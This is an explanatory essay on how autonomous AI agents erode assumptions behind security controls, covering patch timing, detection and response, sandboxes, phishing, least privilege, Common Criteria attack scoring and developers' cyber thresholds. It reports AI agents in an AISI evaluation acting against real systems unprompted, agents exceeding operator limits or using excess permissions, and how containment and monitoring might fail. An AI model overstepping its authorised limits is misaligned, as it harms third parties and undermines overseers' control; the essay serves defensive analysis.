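# Capability thresholds at which autonomous AI systems outpace security controls

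## Security controls, autonomous agents and thresholds

A security control is any measure that prevents, detects, limits or repairs unauthorised action on a computer system. Every control rests on assumptions about the attacker's skill, speed, patience and funding. For most of the history of computing, the attacker was a person, perhaps with some automated help. AI companies now sell systems that can plan and carry out a long series of technical steps without a person directing each one, and some of those systems can break into test networks. A capability threshold is a level of ability, stated in advance, at which an AI developer or a defender must introduce stronger controls.

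Setting a sensible threshold, and determining whether an AI system has reached it, requires terms from both computer security and AI research. Work in the two fields is only partly connected. In *Cyber-Capable AI Agents*, Siddik (2026) found the relevant evidence scattered across studies of agent security, tests of cyber ability, work on containment and incident reports.

### What a control does

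In December 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on cyber security, gave British organisations a list of defensive advice. The list, as reported in Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), is mostly ordinary good practice and includes an example of each job a security control can do.

Passkeys help prevent break-ins by replacing the password with a cryptographic key on the user's phone or laptop, so an attacker has no password to guess or trick someone into revealing. Continuous monitoring helps detect break-ins, with software or staff watching for signs such as an administrator's account logging in at an odd hour from an unfamiliar machine. Isolation limits the damage, because a team that can cut one infected computer off from the rest loses only that computer. Backups are for recovery, and the NCSC specifies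 *tested* backups because a backup that nobody has restored from may not work when it is needed.

The controls an organisation needs, and how strong they must be, depend on who it expects to attack it. A threat model describes what someone wants to protect, who might attack it, what those attackers want and what they can do. A dental practice might reasonably plan for criminals who send the same fraudulent email to a hundred thousand addresses, but not for a foreign intelligence service that can spend three months on one target. Skilled attackers are scarce and expensive, and they have more valuable targets than dental records.

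AI developers have borrowed the method of threat modeling. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, a set of rules for handling dangerous capabilities, OpenAI uses threat models to estimate how likely severe harm is, taking its own protective measures into account.

Cheap automated skill changes only some entries in a threat model. In its annual review, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC judged AI unlikely to change the goals of hostile actors fundamentally but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. Its account of recent incidents is consistent with this. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*, the NCSC saw a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks from September 2026, but the attackers used old weaknesses and did nothing that an ordinary criminal could not have done. They were faster and more persistent, and they spent less. Those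 changes may be decisive for the dental practice, because its threat model left out skilled attackers on grounds of cost.

### Flaws, exploits, patches and sandboxes

A flaw, or vulnerability, is a mistake in software or its settings that could let someone do what the system should prevent. An exploit is a working method of using a flaw to gain access or control. Many flaws never lead to an exploit, and building one has traditionally required a specialist. When Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview appeared in spring 2026, NCSC New Zealand's *The implications of frontier AI models for cyber defence* reported that other leading models could also find flaws, but that making a working exploit was not an automated process for them, whereas Anthropic claimed that Mythos Preview could do both.

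A patch is a change to software that removes a flaw. Patching is a preventive control that works only if somebody knows about the flaw. A zero-day is a flaw unknown to those who could fix it, so called because they have had zero days to do so. A zero-day has no patch, so defenders have to rely on other controls, such as isolation and monitoring.

Publishing a patch can also help attackers, because anyone can study the fix and work out what it repaired. Organisations that have not yet installed it are therefore in some ways worse off than before. The NCSC's advice to fix vulnerabilities within hours, where days might once have seemed prompt, reflects how quickly it expects attackers to move.

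A sandbox is a closed-off environment in which a program can run without reaching anything outside. Web browsers use sandboxes to run untrusted pages, and AI researchers use them to test AI systems. Together with restrictions on network access, a sandbox provides containment, the technical limits that keep an AI system inside its permitted environment. But a sandbox is also software and can have flaws. An AI system that is good at finding flaws in other software has much of the skill it would need to find them in its own sandbox.

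### From language model to autonomous agent

A language model is a program, trained on a very large body of text, that responds to text with text. By itself, it can describe how to rename a file but cannot rename one. An autonomous agent is an AI model that is given tools and a goal, then chooses and carries out a series of actions without a person directing each step.

A developer can turn an AI model into an agent with little more than a surrounding program, usually called a scaffold or harness, that gives the model a goal and a list of tools, such as a web browser or a command line. The model requests a tool, and the scaffold runs it and adds the result to a running record that serves as the agent's memory. The model then reads the record and requests the next action, and the loop repeats until the agent reaches the goal or runs out of time or money. NCSC New Zealand's *A new frontier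 in artificial intelligence* similarly describes models that "perceive, reason, plan and act independently to achieve specific goals".

An agent differs from a chatbot mainly in that it can respond to the results of its own commands. When a command fails, the agent gets an error message back and tries something else, perhaps several hundred times in an afternoon, while a chatbot has only given a wrong answer. Siddik therefore argues that the main security question is now what happens once an agent keeps a memory, reads material from untrusted sources, calls tools and operates close to passwords and network connections, rather than what a model can do in one exchange.

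It also follows that ability depends on both the model and its scaffold. The consulting firm Booz Allen had 18 models try to break into a corporate network and ranked them by how far each got unaided. According to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking*, the 15th-place model matched the leader once the firm gave it a purpose-built attack harness. This is only one test by a consultancy, so the exact ranking is weak evidence. But the result is a good reason to ask what tools a model had whenever someone reports that it cannot do something.

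### A crossing is a relation

A security control is outpaced when its protection depended on an assumption about attackers that an available AI system now makes false. We can therefore say that AI has crossed a threshold only with respect to a particular system and a particular control. People often ask whether AI "can now break cyber security", which has no answer in that general form because it specifies neither.

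Patching is the simplest case. Let *E* be the time an attacker needs to build an exploit once a flaw becomes public, and *P* the time an organisation takes to install the patch. Patching protects the organisation from that exploit as long as *P* is smaller than *E*. In an invented example, skilled people need about 40 days to build the exploit and a new agent needs three. A company that patches every 30 days is safe from the people but exposed to the agent, while one that patches within 12 hours is safe from both. The same agent has therefore outpaced the first company's patching but not the second's.

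If a later agent can find zero-days, the second company's 12-hour patching no longer helps against those flaws, because there is no patch to install. Its safety then depends on its isolation and monitoring. A network's controls therefore fail one at a time, at different levels of AI ability, and a company that loses one may still be well protected by the rest.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced AI models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for attack and defence exercises. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range that represented a small, weakly defended company network, but it got stuck on another range. AISI concluded that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended and vulnerable business systems once someone had gained access to the network, and warned that its ranges were easier targets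 than real environments.

The relational view also reconciles official statements that seem to conflict. In December 2026, after newer models had broken into a much better defended simulated network, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, said the result did not prove that AI could reliably compromise any hardened organisation, meaning one whose systems are configured and maintained to resist attack. He also thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could on their own compromise some share of British business networks. Both statements can be true because some networks are better defended than others. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Haigh noted that the simulated network may have been more secure than many live ones. Calling a system "hardened" therefore means little without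 specifying how well it resists attack.

The word "available" in the definition also matters. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run it without the developer's supervision, so it threatens the dental practice in a way that a model kept inside its developer's laboratory does not.

A developer deciding whether to release a model cannot test it against every network, so it picks a class of targets, defines what the model would have to do to them, and treats success as the signal that stronger protection is needed. This capability threshold stands in for many networks with different security controls. A model will therefore reach it after it can already breach badly run networks, but before it can breach some excellent ones.

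### Two routes to harm

An AI system with strong cyber abilities can cause damage through misuse or unauthorised action. In misuse, a person directs the system to do harm. In unauthorised action, the system acts outside the limits its operator set, with no malicious user involved. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company's account of preparing its model GPT-6 Astra for release, treats these as separate pathways and requires protection against both.

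There are documented cases of people deliberately using AI to cause harm, and of AI agents acting against people without being asked to. Just Security, an online journal on law and security policy, cites a November 2025 report in which Anthropic claimed that a group linked to China had used its Claude models for espionage with minimal human input. It also cites a month-long operation, again assisted by Claude, that stole large amounts of data from Mexican government agencies. AISI's *Incident Report* concerns a routine cyber evaluation in which AI agents took sustained action against real people and organisations, though nobody at AISI had asked them to.

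The routes need different defences. Developers guard against misuse mainly with refusals, classifiers (smaller programs that screen requests and replies) and rules about who gets access. These safeguards do little about an agent that exceeds its limits during an innocent task, because there may be no suspicious request to refuse. Developers then need training that makes the model respect its limits, monitoring that can stop it when it does not, and containment. An agent can also exceed its limits during training or testing, months before release, whereas customers can misuse a model only once they have access to it.

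Some cases are hard to classify. If an outsider plants instructions in a web page and an agent follows them, the agent has gone beyond what its operator allowed, but a person directed the harm. That makes it misuse, even though the useful defences are more like those for an agent that exceeds its limits on its own.

### Capability, propensity and opportunity

Capability (whether an AI system can do something), propensity (how often it does so when free to) and opportunity (whether its circumstances allow it) are separate matters. AISI's incident involved all three. AISI had given its agents internet access to match the tools a real attacker would have, and in a small number of runs the agents used it to act against real systems, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The agents had the capability, and their propensity seems to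 have been low, given how few runs went wrong. The internet access gave them the opportunity. AISI afterwards tightened that access and added real-time monitoring, which would have worked equally well whatever the agents were inclined to do.

An AI system can become more capable without becoming more prone to unauthorised actions. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra considerably better than its predecessor at finding and exploiting flaws, and also far more likely to stay within its authorised scope. OpenAI was testing its own product, but the combination is not surprising.

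An agent with a low propensity for bad behavior can still behave badly many times if it runs very often. At one bad run in ten thousand, an operator with a million runs a month should expect about a hundred bad runs. Propensity matters much less for misuse, because a person supplies the intention and the question becomes whether the safeguards hold. Opportunity still matters, because even an attacker with a capable model faces obstacles. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI's list of them: the safeguards and monitoring on the model, the need to get into the target network, and any security team that is watching.

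### Why the question became practical in 2026

Two announcements in late 2026 turned this from a planning exercise into a practical problem. On 1 September, OpenAI declared that GPT-6 Astra had reached "Critical", the top cyber threshold in its framework. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that the two OpenAI models, running with their cyber safeguards switched off, had solved the institute's hardest cyber range. AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the range, and the models solved it the first time the institute used it, as The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) noted. The NCSC responded by telling organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date, though few will have a list of which assumptions no longer hold.

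## Writing down what each control assumes about an attacker

A defender can start such a list by asking how much effort an attacker would need to get past each control. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) took this idea from analysts of physical security. The effort needed to get past a mechanism is its "work factor", which the designer compares with the resources of a likely attacker.

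"The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) gives the example of a four-letter password, which has 26⁴, or 456,976, possibilities. Someone who types one guess every five seconds needs about 26 days to try them all, which may be protection enough. The paper also considers an industrial spy with a large computer that tries a million passwords a second, which would take less than half a second. Whether the password is adequate therefore depends on how fast the attacker can guess.

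Saltzer and Schroeder thought the work factor principle applied imperfectly to computers, because systematic guessing often can't defeat a mechanism. The attacker then has to wait for the hardware to fail or look for a mistake in how the mechanism was built, and they considered it very difficult to estimate how long that search would take. AI agents are now good at searching for such mistakes. Defenders previously had to rely mostly on expert opinion, but a tester can now run an agent against the same system fifty times and record how long each attempt took and what it cost. The result is only an upper bound on the work factor, since a better agent or a cleverer person may need less time or money.

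### Turning a control into a claim that can fail

A typical list of controls has entries such as "we patch monthly", "we monitor the network" and "staff receive training". These may all be true on the day the company is robbed. To make an entry testable, the defender has to add an attacker and a number:

*This control protects this asset from this attacker as long as this quantity stays above (or below) this number.*

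A defender can restate "we patch monthly" as "monthly patching protects the booking server from criminals as long as they need more than 30 days to turn a published flaw into an exploit". A single well-documented exploit built within 30 days, using tools that criminals can get, refutes the claim. The defender should also write down in advance what result would count as a refutation, because it is easy to decide after an unwelcome result that the test was unrealistic.

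Tests of this kind can refute a claim but cannot fully confirm it. Saltzer and Schroeder call security a negative requirement because the aim is to prevent all unauthorised use. A proof would therefore have to show that the designer had anticipated every possible threat. They also warn that concentrating on mechanisms that are logically impossible to defeat may create false confidence in the whole system. For example, an attacker may get around a company's unbreakable encryption by persuading its help desk to reset a password.

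A large share of ordinary controls depends on the seven assumptions below. AI agents make all of them somewhat less reliable, though the evidence is much better for some than for others.

### Attacks take time

Network monitoring does not stop an intruder. It gives somebody else a chance to do so, provided the intruder is still busy when they arrive. The security writer Winn Schwartau expressed the condition as a formula:

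**P > D + R**

*P* is the protection time, or how long the defences delay an attacker (earlier, *P* stood for patching time). *D* is the time to detect the attack, and *R* is the time to respond and halt it.

Schwartau's example is a jewellery shop. The plate-glass window offers negligible protection, so *P* is zero. The alarm detects the breakage within a second, and the robbers assume that the police need two minutes to arrive. The shop is therefore exposed for 121 seconds, and the owner needs to know how much a thief can carry off in that time. For a computer network, Schwartau allowed ten seconds to detect the attack, two minutes to notify someone, five minutes for that person to get to where they could act and two minutes to fix the problem, a total of 9 minutes and 10 seconds. He admitted that he used the five-minute figure to spare his audiences embarrassment. He noted that notification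 alone could take as long as 64 hours, which is the time from five o'clock on Friday evening to nine o'clock on Monday morning.

Suppose a company needs 14 hours to notice an intrusion and another 6 to shut the intruder out, 20 hours in all. If the attack takes 42.6 hours, the company stops it with 22.6 hours to spare. If the attack takes 15.4 hours, the intruder finishes 4.6 hours before the company can shut them out. The company's monitoring is just as good in the second case, but it no longer protects the company unless more than 4.6 hours can be cut from the 20.

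The two attack times are real medians from AI runs on AISI's Zero Energy range. No responders interfered with the agents, and the agents faced no penalty for making noise, so an attack on a watched network might well take longer. But half of all runs are faster than the median, so although the company in the example responds quickly enough to stop the typical 42.6-hour attack, it could still be too slow for the fastest ones.

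Schwartau set *P*, the time that defences hold, to zero for computer networks because nobody knew how to measure it. Running an agent repeatedly against a copy of a network now gives a rough estimate of *P*, at least for that agent. Detection time, *D*, may be harder to measure. Saltzer and Schroeder doubted that a defender could guarantee discovering a break-in, because a clever attacker can undo the records of tampering. If nobody ever notices an intrusion, *D* has no upper limit and the inequality fails however strong the defences are.

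### Skill is scarce

Many organisations depend on a shortage of skilled attackers, though few would list it as a control. The dental practice depended on it when it left skilled attackers out of its threat model. So does an energy company with old equipment that only a few specialists understand. According to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*, the NCSC's 2026 annual review found that critical sectors, including energy, still run many legacy systems that nobody meant to connect to the internet.

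One way to test the assumption is to recruit people without specialist training, give a random half of them an AI system, and count how many in each half complete a task that normally takes an expert. The difference is the AI's contribution. Another way is to run an agent with no person guiding it. This is cheaper but narrower in scope, since an agent that gets stuck alone may succeed with a little help from a moderately competent person. In both tests the AI needs good tools, as Booz Allen's ranking showed.

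The assumption can fail even when an agent's success rate is low. If one attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, the expected cost per success is *c*/*p*. An agent that costs £30 per attempt and succeeds once in 20 attempts (both figures are invented) costs £600 per successful break-in, much less than a specialist would charge for several weeks' work. This calculation holds only if a failed attempt has no further consequences for the attacker. If each failure has a good chance of alerting the defender, who then closes the hole, the attacker may not get 20 attempts.

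### Attention is scarce, so obscure flaws stay unfound

Saltzer and Schroeder pointed out that normal use is unlikely to reveal errors that open an unwanted way in, because normal users don't try to get in where they shouldn't. Somebody has to look for these errors, so they concluded that protection mechanisms should be small and simple enough for people to inspect line by line. Most software is neither small nor simple, and for decades much of it has been safe mainly because nobody with the necessary skill had a reason to spend a month reading it.

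Saltzer and Schroeder also argued that a mechanism should not depend on attackers' ignorance, and that designers should therefore publish its design. They acknowledged a dissenting view, common among people used to military security, that a secret design still makes an attack harder and especially raises the risk of detection. This view has some merit, because a secret design makes attackers probe the live system, where somebody may notice, whereas a published one lets them study a copy in private. AI weakens that benefit if an agent can learn what it needs from a few probes. Testers can measure how many it needs.

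To test whether obscurity still protects a piece of software, a defender can run an agent over it and count the previously unknown flaws that a person then confirms, per hour or per pound spent. Planting some known flaws first makes a low count much easier to interpret. If the agent finds 18 of 20 planted flaws and nothing else, that is mild evidence that the software has few other flaws of that kind. If it finds only 2 of the 20, the lack of other findings is very little evidence.

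The UK government has started something similar with Project DROMOS, in which the NCSC uses frontier AI models to look for vulnerabilities in government software. techUK's *NCSC Annual Review* reports that the pilot uncovered hundreds of potential issues. Some will turn out to be false alarms and others too minor to exploit, but finding that many in a pilot suggests that a good deal of government code had not been closely reviewed.

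### Attackers are few

A security team decides how many analysts to employ based on how many alerts it receives. Suppose three analysts are on duty and each alert takes one of them half an hour, so the team can handle six an hour. If five alerts arrive each hour, the team keeps up. If seven arrive, the backlog grows by one every hour. After a day, 24 alerts are waiting and a new one sits for four hours before anybody opens it, which adds four hours to *D*. The team's detection time therefore depends on an unwritten assumption about how many people are attacking.

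The quantity to measure is how many targets one operator can pursue at once with an agent adapting to each. Sending the same fraudulent email to a hundred thousand people has been easy for years, but filters catch most copies after the first few. Controls that rely on this repetition would be less effective against two hundred intrusions that are all different.

There is some evidence that this has begun. According to ITPro, the security company CrowdStrike claims that a China-linked group it calls Vapor Panda used AI agents to support attacks on more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries within 11 days, or about 18 organisations a day. CrowdStrike sells protection against such groups, and "support" could mean anything from drafting emails to running the intrusion. It is hard to calculate how much the agents added without knowing how many people worked for the group or how many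 of the attacks succeeded. The figure gives defenders a reason to test the assumption, but it does not show whether the assumption holds.

Outside help also depends on there being few attackers. In the year to 31 August 2026, the NCSC received 1,831 reports of cyber attacks, of which 337 needed its support. An organisation whose recovery plan begins with a call to the NCSC assumes that several hundred others are not calling in the same week.

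### An isolated environment stays isolated

In the simplest computer Saltzer and Schroeder describe, each program may use only the memory between two recorded limits, and the hardware checks every read and write against them. The isolation is complete as long as no ordinary program can change the limits. This is close to a claim that a test could refute, and modern sandboxes rely on longer versions of it.

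Real environments have exceptions because software needs updates, administrators need a way in, and backups have to go somewhere. According to Schwartau, actual networks differ from the diagram because administrators do not know every entrance and exit, and because people switch controls off for maintenance and forget to switch them back on. He granted that disconnecting a network altogether gives perfect security, but thought it defeated the purpose of having one.

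The defender should therefore write down the exceptions, since each is a separate assumption. For example, "the test environment is isolated" becomes "the only traffic that leaves the test environment goes to the update server, and the update server passes nothing on". To check this claim, a tester gives an agent inside the environment a reason to get out, and records traffic at the boundary with equipment the agent cannot reach. If any traffic reaches another destination, the claim is false. Even before a test, the list of exceptions can show that the environment is not isolated, as with the internet access in AISI's incident.

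### Deceiving staff is costly

Organisations train staff to recognise fraudulent messages. This training relies partly on the assumption that a very convincing deception takes a person hours of research and conversation, so most employees will only receive mass-produced ones.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at AISI, Oxford and other universities, provides evidence on how well AI replaces that labour. It reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. In the first, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. The AI systems shifted opinion by 8.2 points more than ordinary online workers, 5.6 points more than the best performers from a persuasion tournament, and 4.6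 points more than elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had chosen the topics themselves, had about eight paid hours to prepare, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

A later experiment measured real donations to Save the Children instead of opinions. The AI was more than three times as effective at raising them as professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm.

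The AI systems' advantage seems to come from volume. They wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, and gave the debaters a coaching tool built around the AI that had beaten them, the difference was 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to +1.6). The headline result is therefore less alarming for fraud than it looks, because messages to an accounts department are usually short, and a long series of well-sourced facts about an overdue invoice would seem odd.

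But even a tie undermines the assumption that persuading many people is expensive. Debaters in the study earned £30 an hour and canvassers £140, and each could give attention to only a limited number of conversations. Software that equals a coached debater can hold thousands at once. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly note that a shortage of human workers has historically limited scams.

Still, nobody in these experiments tried to trick an employee into handing over a password. The participants had agreed to a conversation about politics or charity. They had no training to be suspicious, no procedure for checking a caller's identity and no job at risk. The study therefore casts serious doubt on the assumption but doesn't refute it. A direct test would have AI systems and skilled human testers write to matched groups of staff at companies that had consented, then compare the cost per employee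 who takes the harmful step. It should also count how many employees report the message, because one prompt report can protect the rest of the staff.

### A trusted account acts as its owner intends

Saltzer and Schroeder use the word "principal" for whatever a computer system grants permissions to, and call it the unit of accountability. A computer can check that a request came from a particular account, but not what the account's owner wanted. They thought the biggest complication in shared systems was that the intruder may be an otherwise legitimate user.

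The most familiar way for the assumption to fail is theft, where someone else logs in with the owner's credentials. A defender can measure this by letting authorised testers use a real account and timing how long it takes anyone to notice. In a newer kind of failure, an employee gives an agent access to their account for an ordinary task, and the agent does something with it that the employee never wanted. Every log entry then shows a valid user doing permitted things. A defender can test for this by giving an agent more permissions than its task requires and counting the runs in which it uses the extra ones. Unlike nearly all the other measurements here, this one measures propensity.

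Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege limits the damage by giving every program and user only the permissions needed for the job. Their principle of separation of privilege also limits it, by requiring two keys held by different parties, as with a bank's safe-deposit box. Separation of privilege assumes that the two parties will not make the same mistake. Suppose that one agent proposes payments, another approves them, and each wrongly accepts a fraudulent invoice 1% of the time. If their errors are independent, a fraudulent invoice gets through once in 10,000 times. But if they are two copies of the same model, and the second repeats the first one's error half the time, it gets through once in 200 times. A company can measure how often the errors coincide by giving both agents the same fraudulent invoices.

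### Scoring an attack

When speed and skill are easy to obtain, several assumptions can fail together, so a common scale is useful. Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products, has used one for years. Evaluators following its *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022) add up points for five factors to work out the "attack potential" that an attack requires. A higher total means that fewer attackers could carry out the attack.

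The table gives the points from the 2022 edition and two scores for an invented attack on a remote-access product with an unpublished flaw. The first score is for an attack by a human team, and the second is for one in which an agent supplies the speed and expertise. All the inputs are illustrative.

| Factor | Points available | Human team | With an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 0 up to a day; 1 a week; 2 two weeks; 4 a month; 7 two months; 10 three; 13 four; 15 five; 17 six; 19 longer | 7 (two months) | 1 (a week) |
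| Expertise | 0 layman; 3 proficient; 6 expert; 8 multiple experts | 6 (expert) | 0 (layman) |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 public; 3 restricted; 7 sensitive; 11 critical | 3 (restricted) | 3 (restricted) |
| Window of opportunity | 0 unlimited; 1 easy; 4 moderate; 10 difficult | 1 (easy) | 1 (easy) |
| Equipment | 0 standard; 4 specialised; 7 bespoke; 9 multiple bespoke | 4 (specialised) | 4 (specialised) |
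| **Total** | | **21** | **9** |

Common Criteria rates an attack with a total of 0 to 9 points as Basic, 10 to 13 as Enhanced-Basic, 14 to 19 as Moderate, 20 to 24 as High, and anything above that as Beyond High. The agent lowers the attack's total from 21 to 9, which moves it from High to Basic. Products can claim one of five levels of resistance. A successful attack at 21 points disqualifies only products that claim the top level, but at 9 points the same attack disqualifies products at all five levels, even though the products have not changed.

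An evaluator could dispute the expertise and equipment scores in the second column. The total of 9 is at the upper edge of Basic, and if the person running the agent still needs to be proficient, it rises to 12, or Enhanced-Basic. Common Criteria classes anything that anyone can download as standard equipment, which would include an open-weight agent. It classes equipment as bespoke only if it is very expensive or its distribution is controlled. If the only suitable agent is one that its developer offers to a few vetted customers, equipment scores 7 points instead of 4. With both adjustments the total is 15, or Moderate. The attack becomes easier on any of these readings, but how much easier depends largely on who can get the agent.

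Common Criteria already has rules that suit this situation, although they were written with other tools in mind. Time, expertise and equipment can partly substitute for one another, and the evaluator should use the less expensive combination when scoring how an attacker would exploit the flaw. Normally a less expert attacker can do less with equipment, but Common Criteria includes an exception for easy-to-use attack tools that other people create and distribute freely, which fairly describes a good open-weight agent.

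The attack-potential scale is much too coarse to show whether defenders can respond in time. A worked example in Common Criteria involves a computer terminal locked with a four-digit code. The code can't contain repeated digits or runs such as 7654, which leaves 5,026 possibilities. The terminal allows about 60 guesses an hour, so a patient layman gets in after 42 hours on average, and the attack scores 1 point. By the same table, cutting an attack from 42.6 hours to 15.4 lowers the score by only one point, although the company that needed 20 hours to respond could stop only the slower attack. Defenders need the score to judge who could carry out an attack, but they also need the time-based test to judge whether anyone could stop it.

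Common Criteria describes the point values as "not mathematically proven" and expects evaluators to adjust them for particular technologies. The basic scale does not account for luck, so an agent that succeeds once in 50 attempts scores the same as one that always succeeds, unless the evaluator argues for a different rating. The scale also rates flaws one at a time, although Common Criteria warns that several flaws that are each hard to exploit may be easier to exploit in combination. ISO (2026) published a fourth edition of the parallel international standard in May 2026, and a formal evaluation should use the values in the edition that the certifying body prescribes.

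### Which assumptions to check first

Most organisations cannot test everything at once, but they can use figures on how intrusions begin to decide what to test first. According to ITPro, the NCSC's review found that 88% of incidents at large organisations began with attackers exploiting a public-facing application or a remote-access service, sending a phishing message, or misusing a valid account. techUK's summary adds that most successful attacks still use known vulnerabilities, weak credentials and social engineering (deceiving people).

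The first two routes mainly test the assumptions about time, skill and attention. Phishing tests the assumption about how much effort deception takes, and the misuse of valid accounts tests the trust placed in them. None of the four routes directly tests isolation, though isolation strongly affects how far an intruder gets afterwards. The figures cover only incidents that somebody noticed, so they probably understate the work of the most careful attackers. They also describe the year to August 2026, and agents that easily find unknown flaws would change how common each route is. For now, though, an ordinary company is at greater risk from a published flaw it has not fixed than from a secret one.

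That makes patching time the first number to establish. The UK's Government Cyber Action Plan of January 2026 put legacy systems at about 28% of the government's technology estate, according to techUK, and some old equipment cannot be patched at all. The claim "we patch before they can exploit" cannot be true of a machine that takes no patches, so its owner has to write and test a different claim, probably about isolation.

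Averages from other organisations are a poor substitute for an organisation's own times, because an attacker targets the weakest machine when defenders are least prepared. Patching time should run from the day a fix is released until it reaches the last exposed machine. If a company patches most of its servers within two days but leaves one for 90, its patching time is 90 days, whereas the NCSC advises patching within hours. Detection time is best measured in unannounced exercises, because records of past incidents omit intrusions that nobody detected. Measurements of response time should include one taken on a Saturday night, and should run until the intruder has lost access, which may be hours after someone first reads the alert.

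## Setting a threshold that a test can decide

An organisation can measure its own patching and response times, but an AI developer does not have these figures for the networks that a model's users might attack, so it has to rely on a general capability threshold. Most leading developers have published one, but the wording leaves much to the judgement of whoever runs the test.

### The thresholds in force

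OpenAI has two cyber levels, High and Critical. A model reaches High when it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". Carrying out whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" automatically would count, and so would finding and exploiting useful flaws without a person doing the work. Critical has two alternative conditions, and either is enough:

- **Zero-day condition:** a model equipped with tools can find flaws and build "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" across "many hardened real-world critical systems", and needs no "human intervention" to do it.
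- **Whole-attack condition:** a model can "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks" on hardened targets when a person has given it only "a high level desired goal".

OpenAI requires safeguards before release for a model that reaches the High threshold, and during development for one that reaches Critical, whether or not it plans to release the model.

This wording dates from April 2025. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI promised to "evolve" the framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a rewrite was under way. But OpenAI restated both conditions when it designated GPT-6 Astra in September. Mehraj's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported that OpenAI also gave the "Critical" rating to GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model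 for vetted customers, on 5 November. Later that month, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described new safety cases (written arguments, with evidence, that a system is safe enough) and a review at each stage of development. The April 2025 conditions therefore still appear to be in force.

Under version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, a model reaches the "Critical Capability Level" for cyber when it gives "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale". Uplift is the extra ability a person gains from the model. Expected harm is probability multiplied by damage, so an assessor has to estimate consequences as well as test the model. The contents of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, version 3.1 (April 2026), still list a cyber level under misuse. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes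 the new "Tracked Capability Levels" in that version but objects that the framework still relies on internal judgment, with limited external accountability.

Anthropic has treated cyber attacks less formally. Version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it replaced in February 2026, listed as a concern the ability to "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks", and gave zero-day discovery, complex malware and hard-to-detect intrusions as examples. When Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) tabulated the industry's thresholds in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, they found no risk level to list for this one. They did find risk tiers for cyber offences in a separate Anthropic document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which treats novelty, persistence and the extent of automation as relevant.

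The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Every signatory with a sufficiently advanced model must assess four risks, including cyber offence, which the Code describes broadly as enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks. Each developer must define its own measurable risk tiers and justify which risks it will accept, because the Code does not set a threshold.

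OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 in response to the Code and a similar Californian law. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, a secondary source, the framework's Tier 3 for cyber offence closely resembles the zero-day condition. But this framework concerns incidents that kill more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property, while the Preparedness Framework concerns thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If Blockport's summary is accurate, OpenAI uses almost the same ability as the warning sign for two sizes of disaster, one causing roughly a hundred times as much financial damage as the other. The level therefore seems unlikely to have been derived from an estimate of either.

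The other developers' thresholds, as Jackson and colleagues recorded them in January 2026, differ mainly in how much they specify:

| Developer | What the model would have to do | What the wording specifies |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Let a moderately skilled person find valuable new flaws and automate their exploitation | The person's skill (undergraduate-level knowledge of attacks); a comparison with other public tools |
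| Microsoft (Critical) | Let a low-skilled person find and exploit major flaws, or let a well-funded expert use novel strategies on hardened targets | The attacker's skill, loosely |
| Meta | Take over a company-sized network unaided, exploit zero-days in popular software before anyone can patch them, or run long frauds at scale | Defences (fully patched, with multi-factor login); flaws that take expert teams at least a month to find |
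| G42 | Automate powerful attacks that could cause critical damage | Very little |
| Magic | Cut an expert attacker's costs at least tenfold, or give a talented computer science undergraduate a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure | Three months and $1 million of computing, for the undergraduate |

At that time, xAI relied on a basic policy of refusing harmful requests, and Cohere, Naver and Nvidia acknowledged cyber risk without specifying a threshold.

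Amazon's threshold compares a model with other public tools, so once one company releases a dangerous open-weight model, a second company's equally dangerous model would not cross it. This allows every company to follow the least careful one. OpenAI avoids this problem when it decides which kinds of risk to track, because it compares what a model makes possible with the tools of about 2021. The drawback is that an old baseline overstates how much any one release changes.

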